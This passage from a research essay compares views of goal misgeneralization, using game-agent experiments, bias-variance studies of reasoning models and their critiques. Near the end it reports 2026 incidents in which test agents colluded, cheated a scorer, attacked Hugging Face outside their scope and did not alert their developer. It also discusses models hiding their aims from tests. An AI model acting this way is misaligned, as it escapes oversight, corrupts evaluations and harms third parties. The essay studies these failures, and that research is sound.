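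The best reply is that Armstrong and Mindermann considered an observer who can only watch, while researchers can also change the prompt, fine-tune the system (train it a little further on new examples), or alter one feature of the environment and run the system again. If a language model pursues the wrong target because it is confused, an explanation in the prompt should redirect it. If it understands the explanation and still pursues the wrong target, confusion is a much less likely cause. This test still relies on the modest assumption that a system which wants something will use relevant information to get it.

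Barnett's lander can't read an explanation, but it may not matter whether its goal is to land on red ground or it mistakes red ground for a pad, because both descriptions predict where it will land. For a system this simple, the three-way sorting measures which outcome the system reliably produces, which is enough to test the two views. The difference between a goal and a mistake matters more for systems that can learn, hide their aims or respond to correction.

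### Choosing a proxy goal before the test

Experimenters who look for a goal after a system has failed can usually find one that fits, so they should name the proxy goal in advance and predict how well the system will achieve it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the situations in which such a test can work. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A maze is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. Stating C also specifies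 how low a reward has to be.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops within 0.001 of the best possible score, it may well produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their result doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a mouse. To find out, researchers need to test the mouse in mazes that are mostly distinguishing.

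Even a very large shift between training and test data can fail to distinguish two goals. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. One model, fine-tuned only on Python programming, chose correctly on 84% of questions about American history. But reward models often chose badly when a prompt offered a bribe, such as $100, for a wrong answer. Clymer and colleagues think the models had partly learned to prefer responses that resembled ordinary internet text. In the history test, that preference usually favored the same response as the intended goal, so a high score didn't show which of the two the model had learned.

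Naming several proxies is also wise. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be trying to move right or to reach the tall wall there. Either way, it would be competently pursuing something other than the coin, but the two proxies predict different behaviour if the wall moves.

### Changing triggers and skills separately

A shift that breaks both triggers and skills can hide a wrong goal, so researchers should test shifts that break only one before testing shifts that break both.

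The agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres in the wrong order still navigated well, but it got stuck near the top of the map when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. An experimenter who tried only one of these shifts could have cited the agent as evidence for either view, depending on which one they tried.

Language models need similar controls. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines a method in which developers add to the training prompts an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, hoping the model will show the trait only when it sees the instruction. But a good trait from the same training can also weaken without the instruction, because the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Rewording the instruction during training can restore the good trait, but also brings back more of the unwanted one. A researcher who overlooked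 the change in prompts might think the good trait had failed to generalize, when only the instruction that triggered it was missing.

The choice of shifts can also bias the result. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They suggest taking features that stayed fixed throughout training, varying them in tests and counting how often goal misgeneralization follows. In one of their hypothetical examples, an assistant learns to book restaurant meals before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking them during it, when its user wants video calls. The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of its training. Testing a random sample of such features would give a much fairer estimate of both shares than a set of striking failures.

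### Testing for skills that remain

When a model performs incompetently, it may have lost a skill, or nothing may have triggered the skill. Brief retraining can help show which. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task in some setting if it can learn to do the task there quickly compared with learning it from scratch. If a lander that ignores blue pads needs ten practice flights to learn to land on them, and an untrained lander needs ten thousand, the first lander almost certainly still had its flying skill.

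Clymer and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called elicitation. Let S be a model's accuracy on a new kind of question after training on a different kind, and let T be its accuracy after brief training on the new kind. Elicitation is S/T, the proportion of what the model could do that it actually does. If S is 60% and T is 80%, elicitation is 75%. T roughly corresponds to the competent share, and elicitation to the intended share. But random guessing on two-option questions would give an S of 50%, and with the same T, an elicitation of 62.5%. Clymer and colleagues therefore also report how much a model improves on a baseline that picks the response to which the untuned model assigns the higher probability.

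Retraining can also teach a skill that wasn't there. Clymer and colleagues used at most 650 examples to limit this, but they still found evidence that fine-tuning had created new circuits for some simple tasks. Some of their tests also contained accidental clues to the right answer, which they removed before measuring T. It helps to compare the results with those of an untrained model and to check whether the skill returns gradually or almost at once. A very fast recovery would suggest that the model had kept the skill all along, like the model trained to respond as Alice.

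Retraining could also reveal what goal an incompetent system was pursuing. Suppose doubled gravity makes a lander crash wherever it goes. The developer could retrain a copy with a reward for landing softly anywhere, then watch whether it heads for the pad or the crater. If it heads for the pad, the lander had kept its goal through the shift and lost only the skill to land. If it heads for the crater, the lander had a wrong goal that was obscured by the crashes. The reward has to be neutral between the two sites, because rewarding landings on the pad would teach the goal that the developer wanted to measure.

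A commenter on *2-D Robustness* proposed another measure of competence: the number of training steps a new system needs to match the original. Researchers would infer a reward function from the original system's behaviour in the new setting, then train the new system until it scores equally well on that function. More steps would mean the original system was more competent. This reduces the need for human judgement about what competence looks like, but its first step is to infer a goal from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann's result undermines.

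### Model size and internal evidence

Repeating the tests on models of different sizes would show whether incompetence is just a weakness of small models. The general-learner view predicts that the competent share will rise with size and that the intended share won't keep up. The heuristic view predicts that skills and values will improve together as larger models learn more rules. Larger models usually train on more data, so a situation that is new to a small model may have been in a larger model's training data. Researchers would have to keep the training data the same or check which situations each model's data included.

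Looking inside a system can help tell two goals apart when they predict the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tried this with their CoinRun agent, which had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level, and whether the coin was visible made no clear difference. This suggests that the critic had not learned that the coin was important.

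The researchers then made the final wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the agent continued right through the wall in all 114 runs that reached it. The critic and the policy had learned different proxies, so internal evidence doesn't always point to a single goal. Researchers should check such evidence by changing the environment or the network and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected.

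### Results that each side would struggle to explain

Joint degradation would be hard to defend if many systems behaved like System A across a random sample of shifts, provided researchers named the proxy goals beforehand and accounted for accidental successes. A few hand-picked cases would be weaker evidence against it, because a defender could say that competence and values usually fail together. If wrong-goal runs became more common as models grew, that would be harder to explain away.

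The general-learner view would be less plausible if large models with varied training were mostly incompetent under new shifts and relearned the lost skills no faster than untrained models. It would also be less plausible if both shares stayed high even though training had rarely distinguished the intended goal from its proxies, because that would suggest that varied training can produce general values as well as general skills.

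The trigger-and-skill analysis has a different weakness. It could explain almost anything, because whenever a system fails competently, someone can say afterwards that the shift must have broken a trigger. To make the analysis testable, researchers have to classify each shift before they run the system. The analysis would then fail if the shifts they expected to break only triggers damaged skills as often as the other shifts did. These counts don't show whether incompetent runs repeat one mistake or vary at random.

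These results would directly concern only the systems tested. If Ruthenis is right that general intelligence is all or nothing, and present systems lack it, then even a perfect System A would show only that heuristics can fail competently, not what happens to the values of a general reasoner. *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* asks whether there is any good case for this argument's assumption that generality is a property separate from particular capabilities. If there isn't, evidence from present systems should carry over gradually to stronger ones.

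People who believe in a threshold could make their claim testable by saying where it lies. If Astra is above the threshold, its behaviour under distribution shift is direct evidence about general learners. If Astra is below it, they need to say in advance what a system would have to do to cross it. Until they do, experiments can refute joint degradation for present systems but not the sharp left turn.

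## Small trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

The cleanest tests of the two predictions use small agents that play simple video games. Researchers can generate as many levels as they like, change one feature and watch where an agent goes. When Langosco and colleagues did this in 2022, their agents mostly kept their skills but pursued the wrong goals.

### Coins, cheese and keys

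The games came from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorizing a few. Agents typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and saw only the picture on the screen. In CoinRun, the only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the trained agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end. Agents from separate training runs behaved the same way.

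The same thing happened in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze game, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere. When it was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. A person who had seen only yellow lines couldn't have known either.

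A third maze game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did well by picking up every key. When the ratio was reversed in test levels, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it headed for the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the run trying to pick them up again. That behavior is closer to incompetence than to competent pursuit of a wrong goal, since the agent can't reach those keys.

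An ordinary success rate can hide this kind of failure. In a repeat of the CoinRun experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The way to the end often leads through the coin, so the standard agent's rate is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. The small gap between the two may only mean that the standard agent had learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends, and so lived long enough to bump into more coins.

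### How much variety corrects the goal

The agent learned to run and jump in all those levels, but the coin was at the end of every one. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere, including near the start, where it had never seen one.

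The agent's behavior was harder to correct in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept navigating by location until the region was quite large, long after the corner had stopped perfectly predicting where the cheese was.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect more systematically in three maze games of their own. They trained agents on ordinary levels mixed with distinguishing levels, in which the true goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

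| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |

They also scored the agents on the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward. Where agents scored badly on the true goal, they scored well on the proxy. They also did well on ordinary levels. The low scores therefore came mainly from competent pursuit of the wrong thing. (Keys and chests has no tidy proxy score, so the researchers counted the keys that the mouse was carrying. A mouse with more than three keys in a maze with only three chests had collected too many.)

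Longer training helped a little. When 1 in 1,000 dish levels was distinguishing, agents trained past the usual 200 million steps slowly stopped misgeneralizing. With rarer levels, ordinary training still did much worse than the specialized methods being tested, even after 1.5 billion steps.

These results are mixed evidence for the general-learner view, whose defenders expect varied training to produce general skills without equally general values. The original CoinRun agent fits that description, but including a modest number of the right levels in training gave the agents the intended goal as well. The trainers knew which levels to include because they had built the proxy themselves. With a real system, they might not know what to vary.

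### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find the right levels without naming the proxy. Their method uses regret, here the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead aims for the policy with the lowest regret under the worst mix an adversary could choose. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores well on ordinary training levels, but the adversary can choose only mazes with the cheese far from the corner. The mouse's regret is then high, so it has to learn to go to the cheese.

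The guarantee is easy to prove when the agent can see the whole level. A perfect policy has no regret on any level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the policy's regret is at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training, so it can't lose much reward there by chasing a proxy. The proof assumes that the adversary can produce the kinds of levels that matter and that the reward is correct in all of them. The second assumption is hard to meet outside a game, because designers may not have specified a sensible reward for situations they never thought of.

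Real training only approximates this. The methods tested keep a stock of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One method, ACCEL, also edits those levels slightly to produce similar ones. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all these methods taught the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one. ACCEL did so in all three games at the lowest share tested, 1 in 100,000, provided it had a program that computed the best possible score for each level.

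Without that program, ACCEL had to estimate regret by comparing an agent's latest score with the best score any agent had achieved on the level during training. In keys and chests, this version of ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom did well by chance on levels where chests were scarce, so the best recorded score stayed low, and the estimated regret was small even for a mouse that hoarded keys.

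An alternative is to train on the levels where an agent scores lowest, which produced the clearest loss of capability in the study. With cheese in the corner, about 80% of the levels the adversary collected had no path to the cheese, so the mouse could learn nothing from them. The resulting agents did poorly even in ordinary mazes. But they had never become competent, so this is weak evidence about whether an established skill survives a shift.

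*CoinRun* describes another remedy, an agent that keeps learning in the shifted levels without any information about reward. In one level where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end, this agent went back for the coin.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

The coin and cheese experiments show that an agent can learn a wrong goal, but not why it learns one wrong goal rather than another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone.

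Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained to pursue. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

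An agent's choices between two unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, even though this training had not specified what to do with them. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much as chess ratings score players, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

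Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, because crosses were the easiest feature to learn, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were also black.

To explain these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, written w, and simulates how training changes them. An object's value to the agent is

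v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's colour and shape, and the matrix S specifies how easily the agent learns each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. The predicted chance of reaching a goal that is alone in the maze is Π = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), so a more valued object is more likely to attract the agent.

Simulated training changes w so as to increase

J = Π + τh(Π).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second contains the entropy h(Π), which is highest when success and failure are equally likely, so a larger τ represents a less reliable agent. The slope of J is proportional to 1 − τv, so training raises the goal's value v until it reaches 1/τ. Any second stage of training starts from the numbers the first stage produced.

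As a simplified example, suppose every feature is equally easy to learn, the agent never confuses one with another, each feature's value starts at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

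After the first stage, a black cross is worth 0.5 because of its shape. The second stage adds the remaining 0.5, split between cross and black. Black ends up with half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on the black cross alone, and red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Offered a red ring and a black ring, this agent would tend to choose the red one, although its latest training rewarded black. Brown and Young also saw old preferences persist in their real agents, a repeated feature grow stronger, and new features gain less value as a result.

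The method fits S, τ and a starting value, 57 numbers in all, to the behaviour of 298 agents, including some that had trained with an irrelevant object in the maze. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.28%, and one that used every stage but ignored their order was right in 87.10%. Including the earlier stages therefore improved the predictions much more than knowing their order.

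The test was easy for the method in one respect, because objects that combine a colour with a shape suit a formula that adds up features. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network. Their category for runs that reach neither object includes both an agent that gets lost and one that has neither object as its goal. The three-way sorting of runs requires separating competence from goals, which would mean splitting that category.

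### Whether these agents are general learners

Each of these agents had learned only one game, which is very narrow for a general learner. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained also had no memory and chose every move using only the current screen, so they could not explore a level, remember what went wrong and try something else. An agent that chases pictures of keys at the edge of the screen seems to be following a rule about things that look like keys.

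Still, an agent needs more than the red-seeking lander's three rules to cross an unfamiliar maze. The networks may do some planning, as the Sokoban network does, but only within one game.

Studies of the internals of such networks also suggest that they lack a single goal. Brown and Young cite a 2023 study in which Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues examined a maze-solving network and found circuits that act as its motivations. Several influences affected where the network went, and their strength depended on context. This is roughly what Turner's shard theory would predict.

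Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze, keeping the mouse's starting point fixed and moving the cheese through 122 positions. Some agents reached the cheese in many positions but failed to reach it in others. What such an agent pursues depends partly on where the cheese is, so it would be misleading to describe its goal as simply the cheese or simply the corner.

The heuristic view therefore seems to be right that these agents' values are local and depend on context. Moving a coin was enough to stop the agent from pursuing what its trainers wanted, but it still ran and jumped as well as before. Capabilities and alignment therefore don't always degrade together, even in small networks trained on a single game.

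These results give little support to the general-learner view, because the agents had few or no general methods of modelling and planning. A burst of new capability didn't cause their goals to fail either, as it would in a sharp left turn. The best explanation is that the agents learned a skill that worked but was triggered by the wrong thing.

### What the experimenters left unchanged

None of these shifts put much strain on the agents' skills. In the CoinRun tests, the coin moved but the enemies, obstacles and controls stayed the same. The mazes were new, but the agents had trained on thousands of others. Even Brown and Young, who tried every pair of objects, changed nothing else. A defender of the heuristic view can fairly say that the experiments tested competence only under conditions that did not threaten it.

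Some of the designs also encouraged the wrong goal. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent six copies of the information about where the dish was and only one copy of the information about the cheese, to produce a clearer case of misgeneralization. When they supplied one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the two goals.

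Joint degradation could therefore still be common, though it isn't universal. The agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down. None of these experiments sampled shifts at random, and a random sample might contain many more shifts like the inverted view than like the moved coin.

### When one fault can cause both failures

Skills and goals might also fail together because they depend on the same judgement. Most of the planning agents that Mingde Zhao studied in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* accepted whatever targets they generated, even impossible ones, and Zhao calls the resulting behaviour delusional. Zhao proposes a separate component that learns to judge whether a target is feasible, so the agent can reject impossible ones. Adding this component significantly improved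 the performance of several kinds of planning agents.

Suppose an agent has to fetch a parcel from a building and imagines entering through a door that doesn't exist. It might walk up and down the wall looking for the door, which would be a capability failure. Or it might walk efficiently to where the door should be and wait there, which an observer could easily mistake for competent pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that recognized its target as impossible would avoid both mistakes.

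This gives some support to the idea that competence and alignment can fail for the same reason. But overall performance doesn't show how much of Zhao's improvement came from better skills and how much from better targets, which would take separate counts. The mechanism also requires an agent that imagines targets and plans how to reach them, so it gives little support to the view that competence and alignment will fail together because AI systems are bundles of narrow rules.

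## Whether language-model failures on hard tasks are consistent or random

The CoinRun agents failed predictably. When the coin moved, agents from separate training runs went past it to the end of the level. Language models are often less predictable, and one model can give several answers to the same hard question. A system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, so failures that change between attempts look more like a loss of competence.

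### The hot mess theory

People who worry about superintelligent AI often imagine that it would pursue one goal with total consistency. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called this property supercoherence and doubted that it comes with intelligence. Humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage their own plans. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they did something badly thought out, and a small change in the prompt's wording could make them do something else. They almost never seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal instead of following their instructions.

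Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. If this is true of AI, its failures should resemble industrial accidents more than a takeover. They should also be less surprising, because an incoherent system would show its faults throughout development, whereas a consistent system with slightly wrong aims might cooperate until those aims clashed with people's interests.

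He tested the theory with a small survey of scientists he knew. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 in all. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without being told the hypothesis. The raters ranked the more intelligent entities as less coherent among living creatures, among organizations and among AI models.

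The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that intelligent creatures may seem incoherent only because people find their plans harder to follow.

Critics pointed out that a very simple machine looks coherent only in surroundings that suit its one rule. A thermostat keeps a house warm, but if someone puts a candle under it, it turns off the heating even as the house freezes. A ranking of coherence under ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence about behavior under distribution shift, where the narrow rules of a heuristic-driven system should cause the most trouble.

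Others replied that power matters more than coherence. By the survey's standard, an amoeba is probably more coherent than a person, but people kill huge numbers of amoebas when they clean a sink. Sohl-Dickstein had partly allowed for this by suggesting that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while the coherent fraction halves, effective capability rises fivefold.

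### Splitting errors into bias and variance

In 2026 Sohl-Dickstein and several co-authors moved from opinions to measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

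Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The measure is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose three models each answer a multiple-choice question 30 times. The options are A to D, and A is correct. Each answer gets a score of 1 for the chosen option and 0 for each of the others. Its error is the sum of the squared differences between these scores and the correct ones (1 for A and 0 for the rest), so a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong answer has an error of 2.

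| Model's 30 answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn:** B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| **Scattered:** B, C and D ten times each | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| **Half right:** A 15 times; B, C and D five times each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |

The stubborn and scattered models are equally inaccurate, but the stubborn one's errors are consistent. The half-right model has the same variance as the scattered one, and its error-incoherence is twice as high only because its total error is lower.

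Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a model family with many sizes. These were among the leading reasoning models of summer 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) and fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench). They also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

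They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and exam questions, they wrote ten versions of the prompt, each with different worked examples, and took three answers to each version, so variance included sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. The leading models could also express uncertainty by spreading probability over the options instead of choosing one. The main results use a different formula from the squared differences above, but both gave the same overall pattern.

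### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In every task and for every leading model, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they split a model's attempts into those longer than its median and those shorter. On the science questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts were much less consistent. Software repairs showed a similar difference between attempts with many actions and attempts with few.

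Developers offer a setting, called a reasoning budget, that controls how much a model can think before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy, and they slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models notice and correct their own mistakes.

Averaging several answers to the same question, known as ensembling, reduced error-incoherence much more reliably. The researchers drew 320 answers per science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, bias stayed the same and variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so an average of ten answers has about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. Ensembling is harder with an agent that acts in the world, since it can't send ten versions of an email and then average them.

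### Larger models

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues grouped the exam questions by how much reasoning they needed, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models' errors were less random on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models had lower bias and variance in every group, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias.

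Results were roughly the same in two other model families, except that error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions in Llama 3. The increases elsewhere were small. RobertM, in the forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, thought that some of them looked like noise and that the original summary had overemphasized them. The researchers now describe the relationship as inconsistent. This gives the hot mess theory little support, but it also gives no reason to expect larger models to become consistent by themselves.

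Model size had its clearest effect on a synthetic task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a function step by step. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its own predictions. Larger networks followed the correct path for longer, and as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

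If this were generally true, it would count against the general-learner view, because alignment would be ahead of capability. But every training example led towards the same lowest point, so the networks had no chance to learn a proxy goal and the experiment couldn't have produced goal misgeneralization. RobertM added that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability. They stopped short of the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path any further, and the formula counts that as consistent error even though they hadn't learned a different goal.

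### What the ratio leaves out

A commenter on RobertM's post argued that high variance between a model's attempts is some evidence against the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, though the commenter did not know how strong that evidence was. A general learner with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it, so it would do much the same thing each time. A model could conceivably pick a new goal at random for every attempt and pursue it competently, but it would probably also change goals halfway through a long project and so achieve very little.

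The heuristic view fits high variance better but doesn't require it. Barnett's lander, for example, has only three rules and would fly to the red crater on every attempt. Joint degradation doesn't require high variance either, since an incompetent system can keep making the same mistake, as the stubborn model does.

RobertM's main objection was that a ratio doesn't measure how large the consistent error is. Suppose that on harder tasks a model's squared bias rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while its variance rises from 0.01 to 0.08. Its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though its consistent error has doubled. If the consistent part includes anything dangerous, the higher percentage is no reason to think the model is safer. RobertM also noted that a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

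The researchers accepted part of this. They replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which was only whether a model's errors agree across separate attempts, and they now use the term "error-incoherence". They had not measured how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt are related. They also agreed that they had sometimes overstated what the results meant for superintelligence, and they promised revisions. They still defend the ratio as a way to study which kind of error remains, since larger models make fewer consistent errors and fewer random ones.

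RobertM also objected that the study assumes away deceptive systems. A model that was hiding its aims would behave well whenever it thought it was being tested and otherwise make the same innocent slips as any other model, so its errors would look random and harmless until it acted on those aims. The commenter replied that there are reasons to expect a scheming system to have low variance. That seems right once the system acts on its aims, but a test can only measure behavior during the test. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

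Another commenter pointed out that consistent pursuit of a goal sometimes requires random behaviour. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would seem erratic to anyone who compared its moves across games. This objection has little bearing on exam questions with one right answer, but it is a reason to be careful about extending the results to powerful systems that negotiate, compete or explore.

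### Other reasons for scattered answers

Making more mistakes doesn't automatically raise a model's error-incoherence. The scattered model in the table makes twice as many mistakes as the half-right one but has half the error-incoherence. The finding about long reasoning therefore needed an experiment, although one reader thought it was trivial because models make more mistakes on hard tasks and mistakes are random. Several explanations fit the finding.

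One critic argued that longer attempts might produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model is answering. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long, winding one can plausibly support any of them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because short and long arguments differ in this way even on a single question.

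The results for reasoning budgets strengthen this objection. When the researchers deliberately let models reason for longer, errors generally became slightly more consistent, so length alone probably doesn't make answers inconsistent. Attempts may often run long because the model has already run into trouble.

A third critique was that error-incoherence groups together failures with quite different causes. For example, an agent might delete a customer database while tidying up a company's files.

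- The agent may have read an instruction to keep the database, then lost track of it over thousands of words of other work. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion should prevent the mistake.
- The agent may never have checked what the database was for. A prompt to ask for more information before any risky step should help.
- The agent may have understood everything and deleted the database anyway, because its values gave the wrong answer in that situation. Neither reminder would change this.

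The critic expected lost information to explain most of the inconsistency in long tasks, and wrong values to explain the least. Nobody had yet run the proposed tests on the study's failures. The tests would be useful because only the agent that understood and went ahead has clearly failed in its alignment, while the other two might have wanted to do the right thing. Variance can't separate these cases, since an agent might overlook the same instruction every time or act on bad values only occasionally.

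### Hard tasks and unfamiliar tasks

Hägele and colleagues varied how difficult the tasks were and how long the models worked on them, but the two predictions are about how far tasks are from the models' training, which the study did not vary. A hard task can be familiar, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand, and an easy one can be completely new, such as following the rules of a children's game from another country. The study's exam questions are mostly hard but familiar, since language models train on many textbooks and exams.

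So the results can't show whether competence and values fail together under distribution shift. A model might make scattered errors on hard chemistry questions and still pursue a proxy goal very consistently when running a laboratory.

A better test would use tasks of equal difficulty at several distances from a model's training. Researchers would also have to look at what the model achieved when it erred consistently. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has probably learned a common misconception, which is not a goal. Under the three-way sorting of runs described earlier, a consistent error supports the general-learner view only if the model competently achieves something other than the intended task.

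### Agents that acted outside their authorized scope

Several incidents in 2026 seem to show this. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days working at OpenAI to reconstruct what had happened, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

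OpenAI gave the agents ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept the results. The attack seems to have grown out of their efforts to learn how the scorer worked.

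The behavior of the agents in OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation looks very much like competence without alignment. They solved difficult problems, divided up the work and kept at it for days. They also often knew they had gone too far, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Confusion about the rules is a poor explanation for this, since the agent stated the rule correctly before breaking it. Only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

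However, the agents' competence was uneven. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators' view that the agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. The agents also expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by an unintended route, but OpenAI may not have used a version that did so. Because the agents read one another's messages, their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared goal than 700 independent decisions would be.

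According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Reece (2026), these agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and some pursued riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. The extra effort sometimes went into a sustained attempt to get around an obstacle, whereas on the exam questions, longer attempts were associated with more scattered answers. The two findings are compatible because an agent could try very different strategies while always aiming for the same score.

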